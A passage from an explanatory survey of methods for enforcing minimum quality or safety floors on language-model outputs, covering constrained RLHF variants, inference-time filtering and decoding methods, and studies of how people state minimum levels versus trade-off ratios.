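where τ is the ceiling and δ is the risk of failure that the developer will accept. The developer sets some prompts aside and trains on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic ceiling:

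mean cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ

The factor K gets smaller as the training batches and the held-out set get larger. The developer then measures the trained model's costs on the held-out prompts and calculates an upper confidence limit for the average cost. If the limit is at or below τ, the procedure returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model.

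With δ = 0.1, the guarantee means that if the developer repeated the whole procedure many times with new data, at most 10% of the runs would return a model whose average cost was above the ceiling. The user with the summaries could easily misread this 90% confidence as a guarantee that 90% of answers are safe. Suppose a policy has a true average accuracy of 5.2, and the developer tests it against a floor of 5 on 4,000 summaries. The measured average needs to be about 0.07 above the floor to pass, so the policy almost certainly passes, even though 49% of its summaries are type A.

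The guarantee also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test. It applies to the learned cost, whose zero point is arbitrary here because Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on rankings without safe/unsafe labels.

In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, the procedure never returned a model above the ceiling. That is just enough trials to support the claimed failure rate of at most 10%, since the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 9.5%. In another experiment, the researchers trained one model per method for each of five ceilings. Safe RLHF met the ceilings of 0, −4 and −7 but exceeded those of −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five.

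### Limits on the probability or size of violations

Between an average floor and a per-response floor there are requirements that allow some violations and limit how many or how bad they are. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, set them side by side for an agent that accumulates costs over a sequence of decisions. For the accuracy of summaries, they become:

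| Requirement | Condition |
|---|---|
| Average | E[a] ≥ b |
| Probability of a violation | P(a < b) ≤ α |
| Average shortfall | E[max(0, b − a)] ≤ s |
| Every response | a ≥ b always |

A limit on the probability of falling short treats an accuracy of 4.9 and an accuracy of 2 as equally bad. A limit on the average shortfall accounts for the size of each shortfall but doesn't restrict how many summaries fall short. With a floor of 5, an average shortfall of 0.15 could mean that one summary in 20 has an accuracy of 2 and the rest meet the floor, or that every summary has an accuracy of 4.85.

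A related measure, *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), is the average over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. If 5% of the summaries are type A and most of the rest are type B, the worst 10% have an average accuracy of 3.5. Some researchers try to raise CVaR without setting a minimum level for it. *Risk-averse RLHF*, as *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, raises the average reward of the worst share of responses instead of the overall average. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) tests this approach on changing the sentiment of text and reducing toxicity. The approach should improve the worst responses, but the user still won't know how good they will be.

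Jiang and colleagues prove that a large enough charge on violations meets any limit on their probability, and that an infinite charge prevents them altogether. The argument is short for the summaries. The best policy under the per-response floor has an objective value of 4.43 after the KL penalty and incurs no charge, so a policy trained with a charge of M must do at least as well after its charges. Before charges, no policy exceeds 8.14. Therefore

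M × P(a < 5) ≤ 8.14 − 4.43 = 3.71

and a charge of 37.1 is sure to keep violations at or below 10%. The exact formula for the policy shows that about 7.8 would do. The bound is safe but loose, so a developer who relied on it alone would get a more cautious model than the user asked for. Jiang and colleagues deal with excess caution in one of their algorithms by cutting the charge by 5% whenever the worst recent episode stays within the limit.

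### Comparing whole distributions

RAD, the method of Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compares the model's costs with those of the reference model at every rank. Sort both models' answers from the lowest cost to the highest, and let Q(q) be the cost below which a share q of the answers fall. The new model *dominates* the reference if its Q is no higher at any rank. The constraint used in training is

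∫ w(q) max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q)) dq ≥ κ

where κ is the required improvement and w sets how much each rank counts. Equal weights correspond to the average cost. Weights on only the highest ranks correspond to CVaR, and a weight on one rank corresponds to a limit on the probability of high costs.

RAD's formula adds up the gains at ranks where the new model is better and ignores the losses at ranks where it is worse. The reference model writes A, B and C equally often. Under the per-response floor, the accuracy of the worst third of the summaries rises from 2 to 5, which contributes 1.0. But the new policy writes C 27% of the time instead of 33%, so accuracy falls from 10 to 5 for about 6% of the ranks, a loss of 0.32. The formula gives 1.0, while average accuracy rises by only 0.68. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint guarantees the full improvement only when these losses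 vanish, and they report that the losses typically approach zero near the end of training.

Even full dominance doesn't put a floor on every response. A model that writes A 30% of the time, B 33% and C 37% dominates the reference, but 30% of its summaries still have an accuracy of 2.

To train a model this way, the developer samples answers, estimates Q from their costs and adjusts a multiplier as in Safe RLHF. Sorting doesn't give a smooth training signal, so RAD uses a smoothed version of *optimal transport*, a method for turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with three random seeds for each choice of w. They required a 10-point improvement and, because the reference model's average cost was about zero, gave Safe RLHF a matching ceiling of −10.

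The cost model classified 55% of the starting model's answers as safe, and 93% of Safe RLHF's. RAD reached 97% with CVaR weights, 92% with equal weights and 88% with the weight on one rank. The last two figures varied by 5 and 10 points between seeds, so only CVaR and some of the other rising weights, which reached about 96%, look like real improvements over Safe RLHF. It isn't surprising that equal weights made little difference, because they bring the constraint close to one on the average.

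The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost in the tail, which its weights are designed to reduce. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR version's answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 29% of cases, more harmful in 25%, and tied in the rest. Results differed by several points between seeds, so this is a small advantage at best.

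### What stricter floors cost

In the summaries example, the best policies under increasingly strict requirements are:

| Requirement | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Mean readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy at least 5 | 0.514 | 0.177 | 0.309 | 7.44 |
| At most 10% below 5 | 0.100 | 0.658 | 0.242 | 5.92 |
| At most 5% below 5 | 0.050 | 0.695 | 0.255 | 5.69 |
| At most 1% below 5 | 0.010 | 0.724 | 0.266 | 5.51 |
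| None below 5 | 0 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 5.46 |

Most of the loss in readability comes from moving from the average floor to the 10% limit. Tightening the limit from 10% to zero lowers readability by less than half a point more. A user who would accept the 10% limit may therefore find the per-response floor acceptable too.

The experiments on language models are less consistent. Kim and colleagues report close to 100% safety for SafeDPO and concede that this strictness makes the model more conservative. RAD gave less helpful answers than Safe RLHF, as scored by the reward model, when it used the CVaR weights or two of the other choices of w. But RePO and HC-RLHF each improved both helpfulness and safety over Safe RLHF. When HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF both gave safe answers, HC-RLHF's had the higher reward in 70% of comparisons on Llama 3.2-3B and 92% on Qwen2.5-3B.

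A stricter constraint can't be the reason for these gains. Any policy that keeps every answer's cost at or below zero also keeps the average there, so the best policy under the average ceiling does at least as well on the training objective as the best policy under the stricter one. If RePO's model was more helpful, the Safe RLHF run had probably stopped short of the best policy its own ceiling allowed. The Safe RLHF model's average cost of −6.92 on Llama also suggests this, because it is far more cautious than a ceiling of zero requires. These comparisons show that better training can mask the helpfulness lost to a stricter floor, but they don't measure that loss.

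A per-response floor can also be impossible to meet for a particular prompt. If a paper is so technical that no plain summary of it reaches an accuracy of 5, an average floor lets more accurate summaries of other papers make up for it. Under a per-response floor, the model has to decline, and the developer must decide in advance that declining counts as meeting the floor.

### A floor on a score

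All of these methods apply the floor to a learned score, so an answer can pass even when its actual quality is below the minimum. Optimisation makes this worse because it favours answers whose scores are too high.

Suppose the accuracy scorer's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. About 5% of type A summaries then score at least 5 by mistake, half of type B summaries score below 5, and nearly all type C summaries pass. Among the reference model's summaries that pass, only 3% are type A. But training also rewards readability, and type A is by far the most readable. The best policy under a per-response floor on the score therefore writes type A 29% of the time, even though every summary it writes scores at least 5.

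Scorer errors also affect an average floor. With the same scorer, an average score of 5 corresponds to a true average accuracy of about 4.2, because the policy tends to produce summaries whose accuracy the scorer overestimates.

Real scorers make both kinds of error. Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model scored advice to call a locksmith as unsafe, apparently because the answer mentioned picking a lock. A per-response ceiling on the score would have ruled out this harmless answer. They add that harmful answers can be scored as safe if they avoid the words that trigger an unsafe score.

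Peng and colleagues' results also suggest that the choice of scorer matters. The cost model rated 96% of RePO's answers on Alpaca as safe, and GPT-4 rated 72%. GPT-4 judged mostly different prompts, so the gap doesn't directly measure the cost model's error. But the scorers also ranked two other methods differently on safety. The cost model put Safe RLHF ahead of stepwise alignment on Alpaca, by 91% to 81%, while GPT-4 put stepwise alignment ahead, by 60% to 51%.

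The developer can allow for scoring error by setting the floor on the score above the level the user needs. With the noisy accuracy scorer, raising the floor from 5 to 7 cuts the share of type A summaries from 29% to 4%. It also excludes most type B summaries, and mean readability falls to 4.8, compared with 5.46 for a per-response floor with a perfect scorer.

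## Applying a user's floor when the response is generated

Safe RLHF and its successors build one floor into a model for everyone who uses it. A user who needs an accuracy of 7 where others accept 5 can't ask the provider to retrain the model for her. But the provider can still apply her floor while the model is answering her.

### Filtering several drafts

The simplest way is to sample N drafts, discard those below the floor and return the best of the rest. This is the constrained best-of-N method that Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) analyse in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. For the user with the medical summaries, the model writes N summaries, a scorer rates the accuracy of each, and she gets the most readable one that scores at least 5. If the model writes A, B and C equally often, the results are:

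| Drafts (N) | Returns B | Returns C | None qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 55.6% | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 86.8% | 12.8% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 99.97% | 0.03% | almost never |

If the drafts include all three types, filtering gives B, but picking the highest weighted sum never does. Every summary she reads also meets the floor, at least according to the scorer. Since the floor is used only in the last step, two users can apply different floors to the same scored drafts.

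Filtering fails when no draft qualifies. If each draft qualifies with probability p, the chance that none of N does is (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.1 and N = 20, this is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Reducing that chance to 1% takes 44 drafts, or 459 if p is 0.01. A demanding floor also leaves fewer drafts to choose from. At p = 0.1, only two of the 20 drafts qualify on average, so the user gets roughly the more readable of two.

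The formula applies to one prompt at a time, so an average p can mislead. Suppose a draft qualifies with probability 0.2 for half the papers and never qualifies for the other half. The average is still 0.1, but the chance that none of 20 drafts qualifies is about 51%.

### When no draft qualifies

The provider can have the model write more drafts, which helps if qualifying drafts are rare but not if they are impossible. No number of failures proves that they are impossible. After twenty failures, p, the chance that a draft qualifies, could still be as high as about 14% (at the 95% level), and ruling out a p above 1% takes 299 failures in a row. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026), a paper on robot control, has a more general but looser bound of this kind, which would require about 800.

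More drafts take more computation and give scoring errors more chances to affect which draft is returned. In Wachi and colleagues' test on adversarial prompts, the share of returned answers that passed the safety filter but failed a second classifier rose from 9.1% with one draft to 13.4% with 256, though it fell when they ranked the answers with a different reward model. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) proposes a cautious way to choose the number of drafts, N. The developer estimates the improvement over a single draft for several values of N, picks the N with the highest lower confidence bound, and uses one draft if the data don't support any improvement.

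Another fallback is to return the least bad draft. If there is one floor, this is the draft with the smallest shortfall, but if there are several, the provider has to combine the shortfalls. *Constraint-Bound Agnostic Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which is about searching for good designs when each test is expensive, adds them up. The sum depends on the scales of the scores, so adding shortfalls brings back weights that nobody chose. Suppose the user requires at least 5 for both readability and accuracy, and the model has produced only drafts A and C. A is 3 points short on accuracy and C is 1 point short on readability, so the provider returns C. If the readability scorer used a scale ten times as large, C would be 10 points short and the provider would return A instead.

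The provider can also relax the floor and tell the user, for example, that the best of 20 drafts has an accuracy of 4.3, so she can decide whether to read it. Or the model can decline to answer, as Wachi and colleagues' procedure does. For someone who may act on a medical summary, either is better than silently returning the least bad draft, which turns her must-have into a preference. If a 4.3 means the summary gives a wrong dose, the model should decline.

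### The satisficing hypothesis

Filtering applies the floor after the drafts are complete. SITAlign, the method in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, applies it while the model is writing. The method draws on Herbert Simon's work on *satisficing*, or settling for what is good enough. The paper hypothesizes that people find a response acceptable on a secondary quality, such as harmlessness, once it scores above some threshold, and that improving the primary quality is then more useful.

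To test this, the researchers took prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF test set and generated 20 responses to each with the language model Zephyr-7B-β. A reward model scored their harmlessness between −36 and 0. They divided this range into six equal bands and had GPT-4 judge whether the responses in each band were harmless. The share judged harmless rose with the score and was over 90% for scores above −12. The researchers concluded that a floor of −12 is enough and that there is no need to maximise the score.

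The sample may have been small. The paper uses N for both the number of responses in each band and the number of responses per prompt, which is 20. If N is 20 in both cases, the two bands above −12 held 40 responses in total, and 36 harmless responses out of 40 would be compatible with a true harmless share of about 77% to 96%.

GPT-4's judgements can give meaning to an arbitrary score. Nobody could guess that −12 on this reward model is a reasonable limit, and labelling a few responses in each band is an easy way to find out. But no user took part, so the study can't show where a particular user would draw the line, or whether she would accept a limit above which up to one answer in ten is harmful. Yes-or-no verdicts also can't show that people stop caring about further improvement above the line, because they treat all harmless responses as equally good. The paper says that acceptable thresholds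 may vary widely between users and tasks, and suggests refining them with human feedback where it is available.

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports that capping a reward at a fixed level left the model unable to distinguish the best responses from merely acceptable ones, and the results were sometimes worse than with the original reward. However, that cap applied to the quality the model was maximising, while SITAlign sets levels only for secondary qualities. A cap does no harm if the user has no use for more of the capped quality.

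### A new multiplier for every token

A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. For each candidate token z, SITAlign estimates the scores that the finished response can expect if z comes next. In the medical example, call these Q_r(z) for readability and Q_a(z) for accuracy. The problem at each step is to

maximise E[Q_r(z)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[Q_a(z)] ≥ b

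where π now gives the probabilities of the next token. The solution has the same closed form as for complete responses, but with a new λ for every token. Each further floor adds another multiplier.

This floor is stricter than a floor on the average over all prompts because it applies to each prompt separately. If a response seems likely to fall below the floor as it is being generated, a higher λ can raise its expected score. But the floor still constrains only an expected score. Suppose the first token determines whether a summary will be of type A, B or C. With β = 2 and λ = 0.622, the expected accuracy at the first step is 5, as required, but 51% of the time the summary turns out to be type A, and no value of λ can then raise its accuracy above 2.

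SITAlign relies on two approximations. To estimate Q_r and Q_a, it considers 10 candidate tokens at each step, has an already aligned model complete the response from each one, and scores the results. To find λ, it uses a quadratic approximation of the dual function at λ = 0, whose minimum can be calculated directly. The dual function itself is convex, but minimising it iteratively for every token would take too long.

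A quadratic approximation works well for small changes only. In the example with the KL penalty, average accuracy at λ = 0 is 2.68 and its variance is 3.26, so the approximate multiplier for a floor of 5 is

2 × (5 − 2.68)/3.26 ≈ 1.43

The right value is 0.622. At 1.43, average accuracy is 9.2, and readability falls to 4.5. For a floor of 3, the approximation gives 0.20 and an average accuracy of 3.1, which is close to the floor.

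The formula in the paper also wrongly divides by the mean of the squared scores instead of their variance, because it approximates Z where the dual function contains β ln Z. Suppose β = 1 and, ignoring the primary score, harmlessness scores have a mean of −15 and a standard deviation of 4. For a floor of −12, dividing by the variance gives a multiplier of 3/16, or 0.19, while dividing by the mean square gives 3/241, or 0.012. Adding 15 to every score and to the floor would leave the optimization problem unchanged but raise the second multiplier to 0.19. Since the zero point of a reward model is usually arbitrary, the formula can enforce the same floor strongly or hardly at all.

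The paper's theorems don't show how much this matters, because they limit how far SITAlign falls short of the best value of the Lagrangian, not how far a response falls below the floor. The bound for the multiplier's error assumes only that the error is no larger than the largest possible multiplier, so a better approximation wouldn't tighten the bound.

### SITAlign against a weighted sum

The researchers compared SITAlign with multi-objective decoding (MOD), a 2024 method that combines the objectives with fixed weights during generation. They ran three tests: helpful answers with a floor on harmlessness, helpful answers with a floor on humour, and good summaries with a floor on faithfulness to the source. GPT-4 compared each method's responses with those of a baseline model that already did well on the primary quality. Each method's score was its win–tie rate, the share of these comparisons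 it won or drew.

SITAlign beat MOD on the primary quality in all three tests, by 22.3% for helpfulness in the harmlessness test and by about 10% in the humour test. MOD scored higher on the qualities with floors. Neither method was better on both, so they may have reached different points on the Pareto front. A smaller weight on harmlessness could have moved MOD towards SITAlign's result, and the KL penalty makes it likely that some weight would match it. Still, the comparison shows that a weight can raise a secondary quality further than the user needs, at the expense of the primary one.

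The researchers set the floors to give a win–tie rate of 50% on the secondary quality. This is a lenient standard, because a method that always returned the baseline's response would tie every comparison and score 100%. At 50%, half of SITAlign's answers were less harmless than the baseline's. Raising the floor increased the win–tie rate at first, but the rate then levelled off while helpfulness kept falling. The researchers take this as support for satisficing, but the same pattern would appear if the model had reached the limit of its ability.

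### One multiplier for all prompts

LARA, the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, calculates a multiplier, λ, once, before anyone uses the model. The developer uses scored sample responses to find the λ that keeps average cost within a ceiling, as in Huang and colleagues' one-shot method, but skips the training that follows. When a user sends a prompt, the model writes several drafts and returns the one with the highest r − λc, where r is the helpfulness score and c is the cost.

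The researchers calibrated λ on 2,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset of human judgements of helpfulness and harm, with 20 responses per prompt. To allow for sampling error, they repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the data and used the 97.5th percentile of the results, which took about two minutes. Their theorem on the calibration error is of little practical help because it applies only with more than 9 million responses per prompt, even if all scores lie between −1 and 1, and β and the largest multiplier allowed are both 1.

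With Llama-3.2-3B and 20 drafts, a series of ceilings gave these results:

| Ceiling on average cost | Multiplier | Measured average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | infeasible |

The model met every feasible ceiling, usually with about 0.13 to spare. However, raising the weight on harm from 0 to 17 lowers the average cost by only one point, because the model can choose only among the drafts it has written. The multiplier jumps between −4.25 and −4.50, which is a sign that the limit is near.

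The ceiling holds on average over prompts like those in the calibration set, so responses to a prompt that invites harmful answers can average well above it. This is a weak assurance for an individual user. If she sends ten requests about one field of medicine, she can infer little about them from the average over everyone's requests.

LARA also calibrates λ for a policy that picks drafts at random, favouring those with a high r − λc, whereas best-of-N always takes the highest-scoring one. With the three behaviours and β = 2, the calibrated weight for an average accuracy of 5 is 0.622. At that weight, A has the highest total, and 20 drafts almost always include an A, so best-of-20 would give an average accuracy of about 2 instead of 5. Real responses vary more smoothly than these three behaviours, and the measured costs above are close to their ceilings, but a developer should still check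 the level that the selected drafts reach.

In tests on 1,024 BeaverTails prompts with Llama, LARA with 20 drafts had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave the model unchanged, according to separate reward and cost models. It was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless, but Safe RLHF did better overall. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the same answers hardly changed with λ. The researchers point out that its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned scorers, so it may not separate the two qualities well enough to detect a trade-off. Alternatively, changing λ may have made less difference to the answers than the learned scores suggest.

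LARA's score worked badly in methods that choose one token at a time, and some of these gave less helpful answers than the starting model, partly because they scored unfinished text with reward models trained on complete responses. SITAlign avoids this by finishing each candidate response before scoring it, which is why it needs so much computation.

### What a new floor requires

| Method | What the floor applies to | To change the floor | Extra work per answer |
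|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Every response returned | Change one number | Write and score N drafts |
| LARA | The average over prompts | Search for a new λ on the stored scores | Write and score N drafts |
| SITAlign | The expected score at each token | Change one number | Complete and score a response for 10 candidates per token |

Generating 20 drafts of a 200-token answer takes 4,000 tokens. SITAlign would need at least 2,000 continuations averaging about 100 tokens each, or 200,000 tokens in all. This estimate is rough because the paper doesn't report running times, but using about 50 times as many tokens is hard to justify for an everyday request.

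LARA's search takes minutes and needs no new responses, so a provider could calculate the multipliers for a range of floors in advance and look up the ones for each user's floor. Filtering needs no advance calculation, and it is the only one of the three methods that applies the floor to each response, which is what most users mean by a must-have. LARA makes more sense for a provider with a limit on average harm across all its users.

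### Several floors at once

Filtering works with any number of floors, but drafts that meet all of them quickly become rare as floors are added. If half of the drafts meet each of three floors and the qualities are independent, one draft in eight meets all three, and a set of 20 drafts contains none that do about 7% of the time. If the qualities conflict, the failure rate is higher. SITAlign's formula also allows several floors, but its experiments use only one. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes MOPO, which also allows several floors but enforces them by fine-tuning the model, so changing the floors requires more training.

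Most recent methods that let a user adjust several qualities at generation time accept weights instead of floors. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) takes one weight for each objective. In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) train one model to be helpful and another to be unhelpful, subtract the second's parameters from the first's, and add a multiple of the difference to a base model. The user picks the multiple. A larger one should make the model more helpful, but the user can't tell in advance how helpful it will be.

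*ProSocialAlign*, by Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025), applies a safety constraint first, then lets the user weight five qualities such as empathy and truthfulness. The developer, not the user, controls the safety constraint. This constraint subtracts a "harm vector" from the model's parameters, which should make harmful text less likely but doesn't check any answer against a minimum level.

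*Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) can change the weights in 0.05 milliseconds, so speed isn't an obstacle to floors. It also puts the scores on a common scale by subtracting the average of the current drafts and dividing by their standard deviation. This keeps a scorer with larger numbers from dominating and makes the weights easier to interpret, but it removes the absolute level that a floor needs. On this scale B's accuracy is −0.2 when the drafts are A, B and C, and it would still be −0.2 if all three were 3 points less accurate. A provider adding a floor to this method would therefore have to apply it to the original scores first. The floor would also make B available. Rescaling alone would not, because it doesn't change which trade-offs the weights can reach, as Karmakar and colleagues acknowledge.

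### From words to checks

Users state must-haves in words, which the provider has to turn into tests a program can run. "Must be under 200 words" is easy to test because a program can count the words and reject any draft with 200 or more. This requires no reward model and leaves almost no room for error. "Must be readable for a twelve-year-old" can become a maximum score on a readability formula such as Flesch–Kincaid, though the formula measures only the length of words and sentences.

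Putting the requirement in the prompt also helps. Banerjee and colleagues warn that instructions in a prompt act only as soft preferences, which can fail when someone rephrases the request. But these instructions can still make qualifying drafts more common. If the instruction raises the share of drafts under 200 words from 10% to 50%, the number of drafts needed for a more than 99% chance that at least one qualifies falls from 44 to seven.

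Checking a requirement such as "must not leave out serious side effects" requires judging meaning, so developers often use another language model to do it. In *MINT* (2026), a training method, a fixed copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reads a list of written criteria, scores the response from 0 to 1 on each, and gives a one-sentence reason. A program then combines the scores into weighted averages. Each must-have needs its own floor, because a response can fail one criterion completely and still have a high average. For example, scores of 1, 1 and 0 on three equally weighted criteria average 0.67, which would pass a floor of 0.6.

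The provider still has to choose the number. A user can't be expected to know what 0.7 means on a judge model's scale, but she can mark which of a few sample summaries she would accept. If she accepts summaries that score 0.71, 0.74 and 0.82 and rejects those at 0.55 and 0.60, her floor lies between 0.60 and 0.71, and for a must-have the provider should start near the top of that range. This is the same method as SITAlign's threshold study, with the user's verdicts in place of GPT-4's. If she rejects summaries that score higher than some she accepts, the judge isn't measuring quite what she cares about, and the provider needs better scoring criteria before any floor will protect her.

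## Whether people state floors more easily than trade-off ratios

All of these methods need a number from the user, either a floor or a trade-off ratio. The kind people find easier to give may not be the kind they give more consistently or stick to once they see its consequences. For example, someone can name a minimum salary in seconds and abandon it a month later for a job they like.

### Arguments for levels and for ratios

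The usual psychological argument for floors is that if people satisfice, as Simon held, they already have a minimum in mind. Research on shoppers gives this some support. According to Green and Srinivasan (1990), in *Conjoint Analysis in Marketing*, people choose in roughly two stages, first discarding every option with an unacceptable feature and then trading off the features of the rest. A floor therefore covers only part of the preference, because people still need something like weights to choose among the remaining options.

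A minimum level is also stated in the same units as the outcome, so the user with the medical summaries can judge whether a single summary is acceptable. To work out a trade-off ratio, she has to compare at least two summaries, each better than the other in some way, and few people have ever had a reason to think in points of readability per point of accuracy.

The argument for ratios is that a user who doesn't know the front can easily set a bad floor. On the quarter-circle front, no point meets floors of 8 on both accuracy and readability. A floor of 2 on accuracy is needlessly low. It gives her a readability of 9.8, but accepting 9.0 would have raised her accuracy from 2 to about 4.4.

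A floor can also be a bargaining position. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, note that people in negotiations often falsely claim that a value is beyond compromise. A user who expects the model to fall short might ask for an accuracy of 8 in the hope of getting 6. If the model takes her literally, her summaries lose two points of readability to gain accuracy she didn't need.

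But a user can pick a ratio with just as little idea of what it will produce. On the same front, a three-to-one ratio left her with a readability of only 3.2.

### Which question is easier

Researchers in multi-objective optimisation have compared ways of asking people for their preferences since the 1970s, mostly through *interactive methods*. In these, the computer shows a solution, the person says what they would like changed, and the computer finds another. Afsar, Miettinen and Ruiz (2021), in *Assessing the Performance of Interactive Multiobjective Optimization Methods*, report a common view that stating desired levels and picking the best of a few solutions are the least demanding ways to answer. The evidence for such views is limited. Only 12 of the 48 experiments in their survey had several people judge the methods independently, and another 18 used a single person, often one of the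 researchers acting as the user.

Several of the 12 put levels up against ratios or weights:

- In Wallenius's 1975 experiment, *Comparative Evaluation of Some Interactive Approaches to Multicriterion Optimization*, business students and managers planned production, inventory and labour for a fictitious company. Geoffrion's method asked them for trade-off ratios, the STEP method asked which objective could get worse and by how much, and a trial-and-error procedure let them type in the levels they wanted.
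- *Capturing decision maker preference* (1997) gave business undergraduates a decision with three criteria. It compared SMART, which uses weights, with two optimisation techniques, to see which captured their preferences best and which they liked.
- A third experiment, with groups of 65 and 72 students, compared five ways of telling the computer where to search next, including desired levels and marginal rates of substitution.

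These designs compare whole methods, so even a clear winner would not fully settle whether floors are easier to state than trade-off ratios. With Geoffrion's method, a person has to judge exchange rates and then decide how far to move, while with trial and error they enter numbers and see the result. If people prefer trial and error, it may be because they like controlling the search, and the form of the question may matter little. Tastes also differ, as in *An experimental evaluation of interactive MCDM methods and the decision making process* (1994), where 24 management students solved two problems with three methods and their preferences among the methods varied significantly.

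A larger recent experiment compares ways of using levels, without a method based on ratios. Afsar, Silvennoinen and colleagues (2024), in *An experimental design for comparing interactive methods based on their desirable properties*, had 164 students in Málaga balance economic, social and environmental objectives. Each student used one of three methods:

- With the *reference point method* (56 students), they stated a desired level for every objective, and the computer returned several Pareto optimal solutions.
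- With *NIMBUS* (44 students), they looked at the current solution and said which objectives should improve, which were fine, and which could get worse, if necessary down to a stated limit.
- With *E-NAUTILUS* (64 students), they started from a poor solution and repeatedly picked the most attractive of several better ones, so every objective improved at each step.

The students rated their agreement with a series of statements from 1 to 7:

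| Statement | Reference point | NIMBUS | E-NAUTILUS | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My preferences were easy to provide (first round) | 5.13 | 5.25 | 5.52 | 0.16 |
| The solution reflected them well (first round) | 4.05 | 5.34 | 4.97 | 0.0004 |
| I had to work hard to find the final solution | 4.60 | 4.27 | 3.84 | 0.01 |
| I felt tired | 4.25 | 4.34 | 2.95 | 0.0001 |
| I am satisfied with the solution I chose | 4.81 | 5.68 | 5.14 | 0.007 |

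All three groups found it fairly easy to say what they wanted, and the differences in ease could well be due to chance. The groups differed much more on whether the answer matched the request. Afsar and colleagues conclude that a reference point is simple to provide in principle, but that students seemed to struggle to choose one. One student wanted to maximise the economic objective and found that "it was impossible".

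NIMBUS also takes levels, but people set them while looking at a real solution. That may be why its users were the most satisfied, though the methods differ in other ways too, and 43% of NIMBUS users started over at least once. The students' written comments are weak evidence for the same explanation. Only 7 of the 56 reference-point users wrote that their final solution was similar to what they had imagined, compared with 17 of 44 for NIMBUS and 26 of 64 for E-NAUTILUS. But when all the students rated that similarity on a five-point scale, the averages were almost identical.

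The experiment suggests that people find it easy to name a minimum level but hard to choose a sensible one. It can't show that trade-off ratios are harder to state, because nobody had to state one.

### Which answers are more consistent

Market researchers have long experience with weights from *conjoint analysis*, in which people rate or rank whole products and an analyst infers how much each feature counted. Green and Srinivasan cite a review of more than 30 studies of how well the results agree when researchers repeat the measurement or change the features, products or method. The median correlation was about 0.75, which is respectable, but it applies to inferred weights rather than ratios that people state.

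Researchers can also ask people for the weights directly. Each person rates every level of a feature from 0 to 10, then divides 100 points among the features by importance. Green and Srinivasan judge that this predicts choices about as well as conjoint analysis, so people can state weights with some accuracy. Green and Srinivasan also list several ways the answers go wrong.

The worst problem is that "How important is accuracy?" has no definite meaning, because the answer depends on the range of accuracy the person has in mind. Srinivasan proposed in 1988 that importance should mean the value of going from the worst level on offer to the best. Suppose the user's true rate is 0.75 points of readability per point of accuracy. Among A, B and C, accuracy runs from 2 to 10, and those 8 points are worth 6 points of readability to her. Readability runs from 4 to 10, also 6 points, so the two qualities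 are equally important. If the model stops offering A, accuracy runs from 5 to 10, worth 3.75 points, and readability from 4 to 6, worth 2. Accuracy now has 65% of the importance, although her rate hasn't changed.

If she keeps saying "equally important", the model will infer a rate of 2/5, or 0.4. B and C tie at that rate, but C clearly wins at her true rate.

Small changes in the questionnaire can also shift the weights. Wittink and colleagues found that the relative importance of price rose by seven percentage points when they added two prices between the highest and lowest of the original three. One possible reason is that people pay more attention to a feature with more levels.

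People also sometimes give the answer that sounds more respectable. In a study by Montgomery, MBA students ranked salary as the sixth most important feature of a job when he asked them directly, but it came first in the weights he inferred from their judgements of whole jobs. Users of a language model might similarly overstate the importance of accuracy because they don't like to admit that they would rather have an easy read.

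Direct ratings can also hide a must-have. Green and Srinivasan suspect that people rate the middle of a numerical range too mechanically, for example giving 5 out of 10 to a car that does 30 miles per gallon when the range is 20 to 40. If the user gives 50 points each to readability and accuracy, and A's accuracy of 2 rates 0 while C's accuracy of 10 rates 10, she would mechanically rate B's accuracy of 5 at 3.75. B then totals 354, and A and C total 500 each. But if 5 is nearly all the accuracy she needs, her true rating might be 9, and B would win with 617. A weighted sum can therefore choose B if the scores first pass through a curve that flattens above the floor, but mechanical ratings replace that curve with a straight line.

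The best matching test for floors would ask people for a minimum level twice, some weeks apart. In the Málaga experiment, which comes closest, students described the same aims after the fourth round as after the first, and were mostly fine-tuning. However, the rounds all took place in one session of about 45 minutes, and the aims were often loose ones such as "a balanced solution". Safe RLHF's annotators agreed more when they judged one quality at a time, which is also a hint, though it concerns agreement between people, not one person's consistency.

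### Whether people keep to their floors

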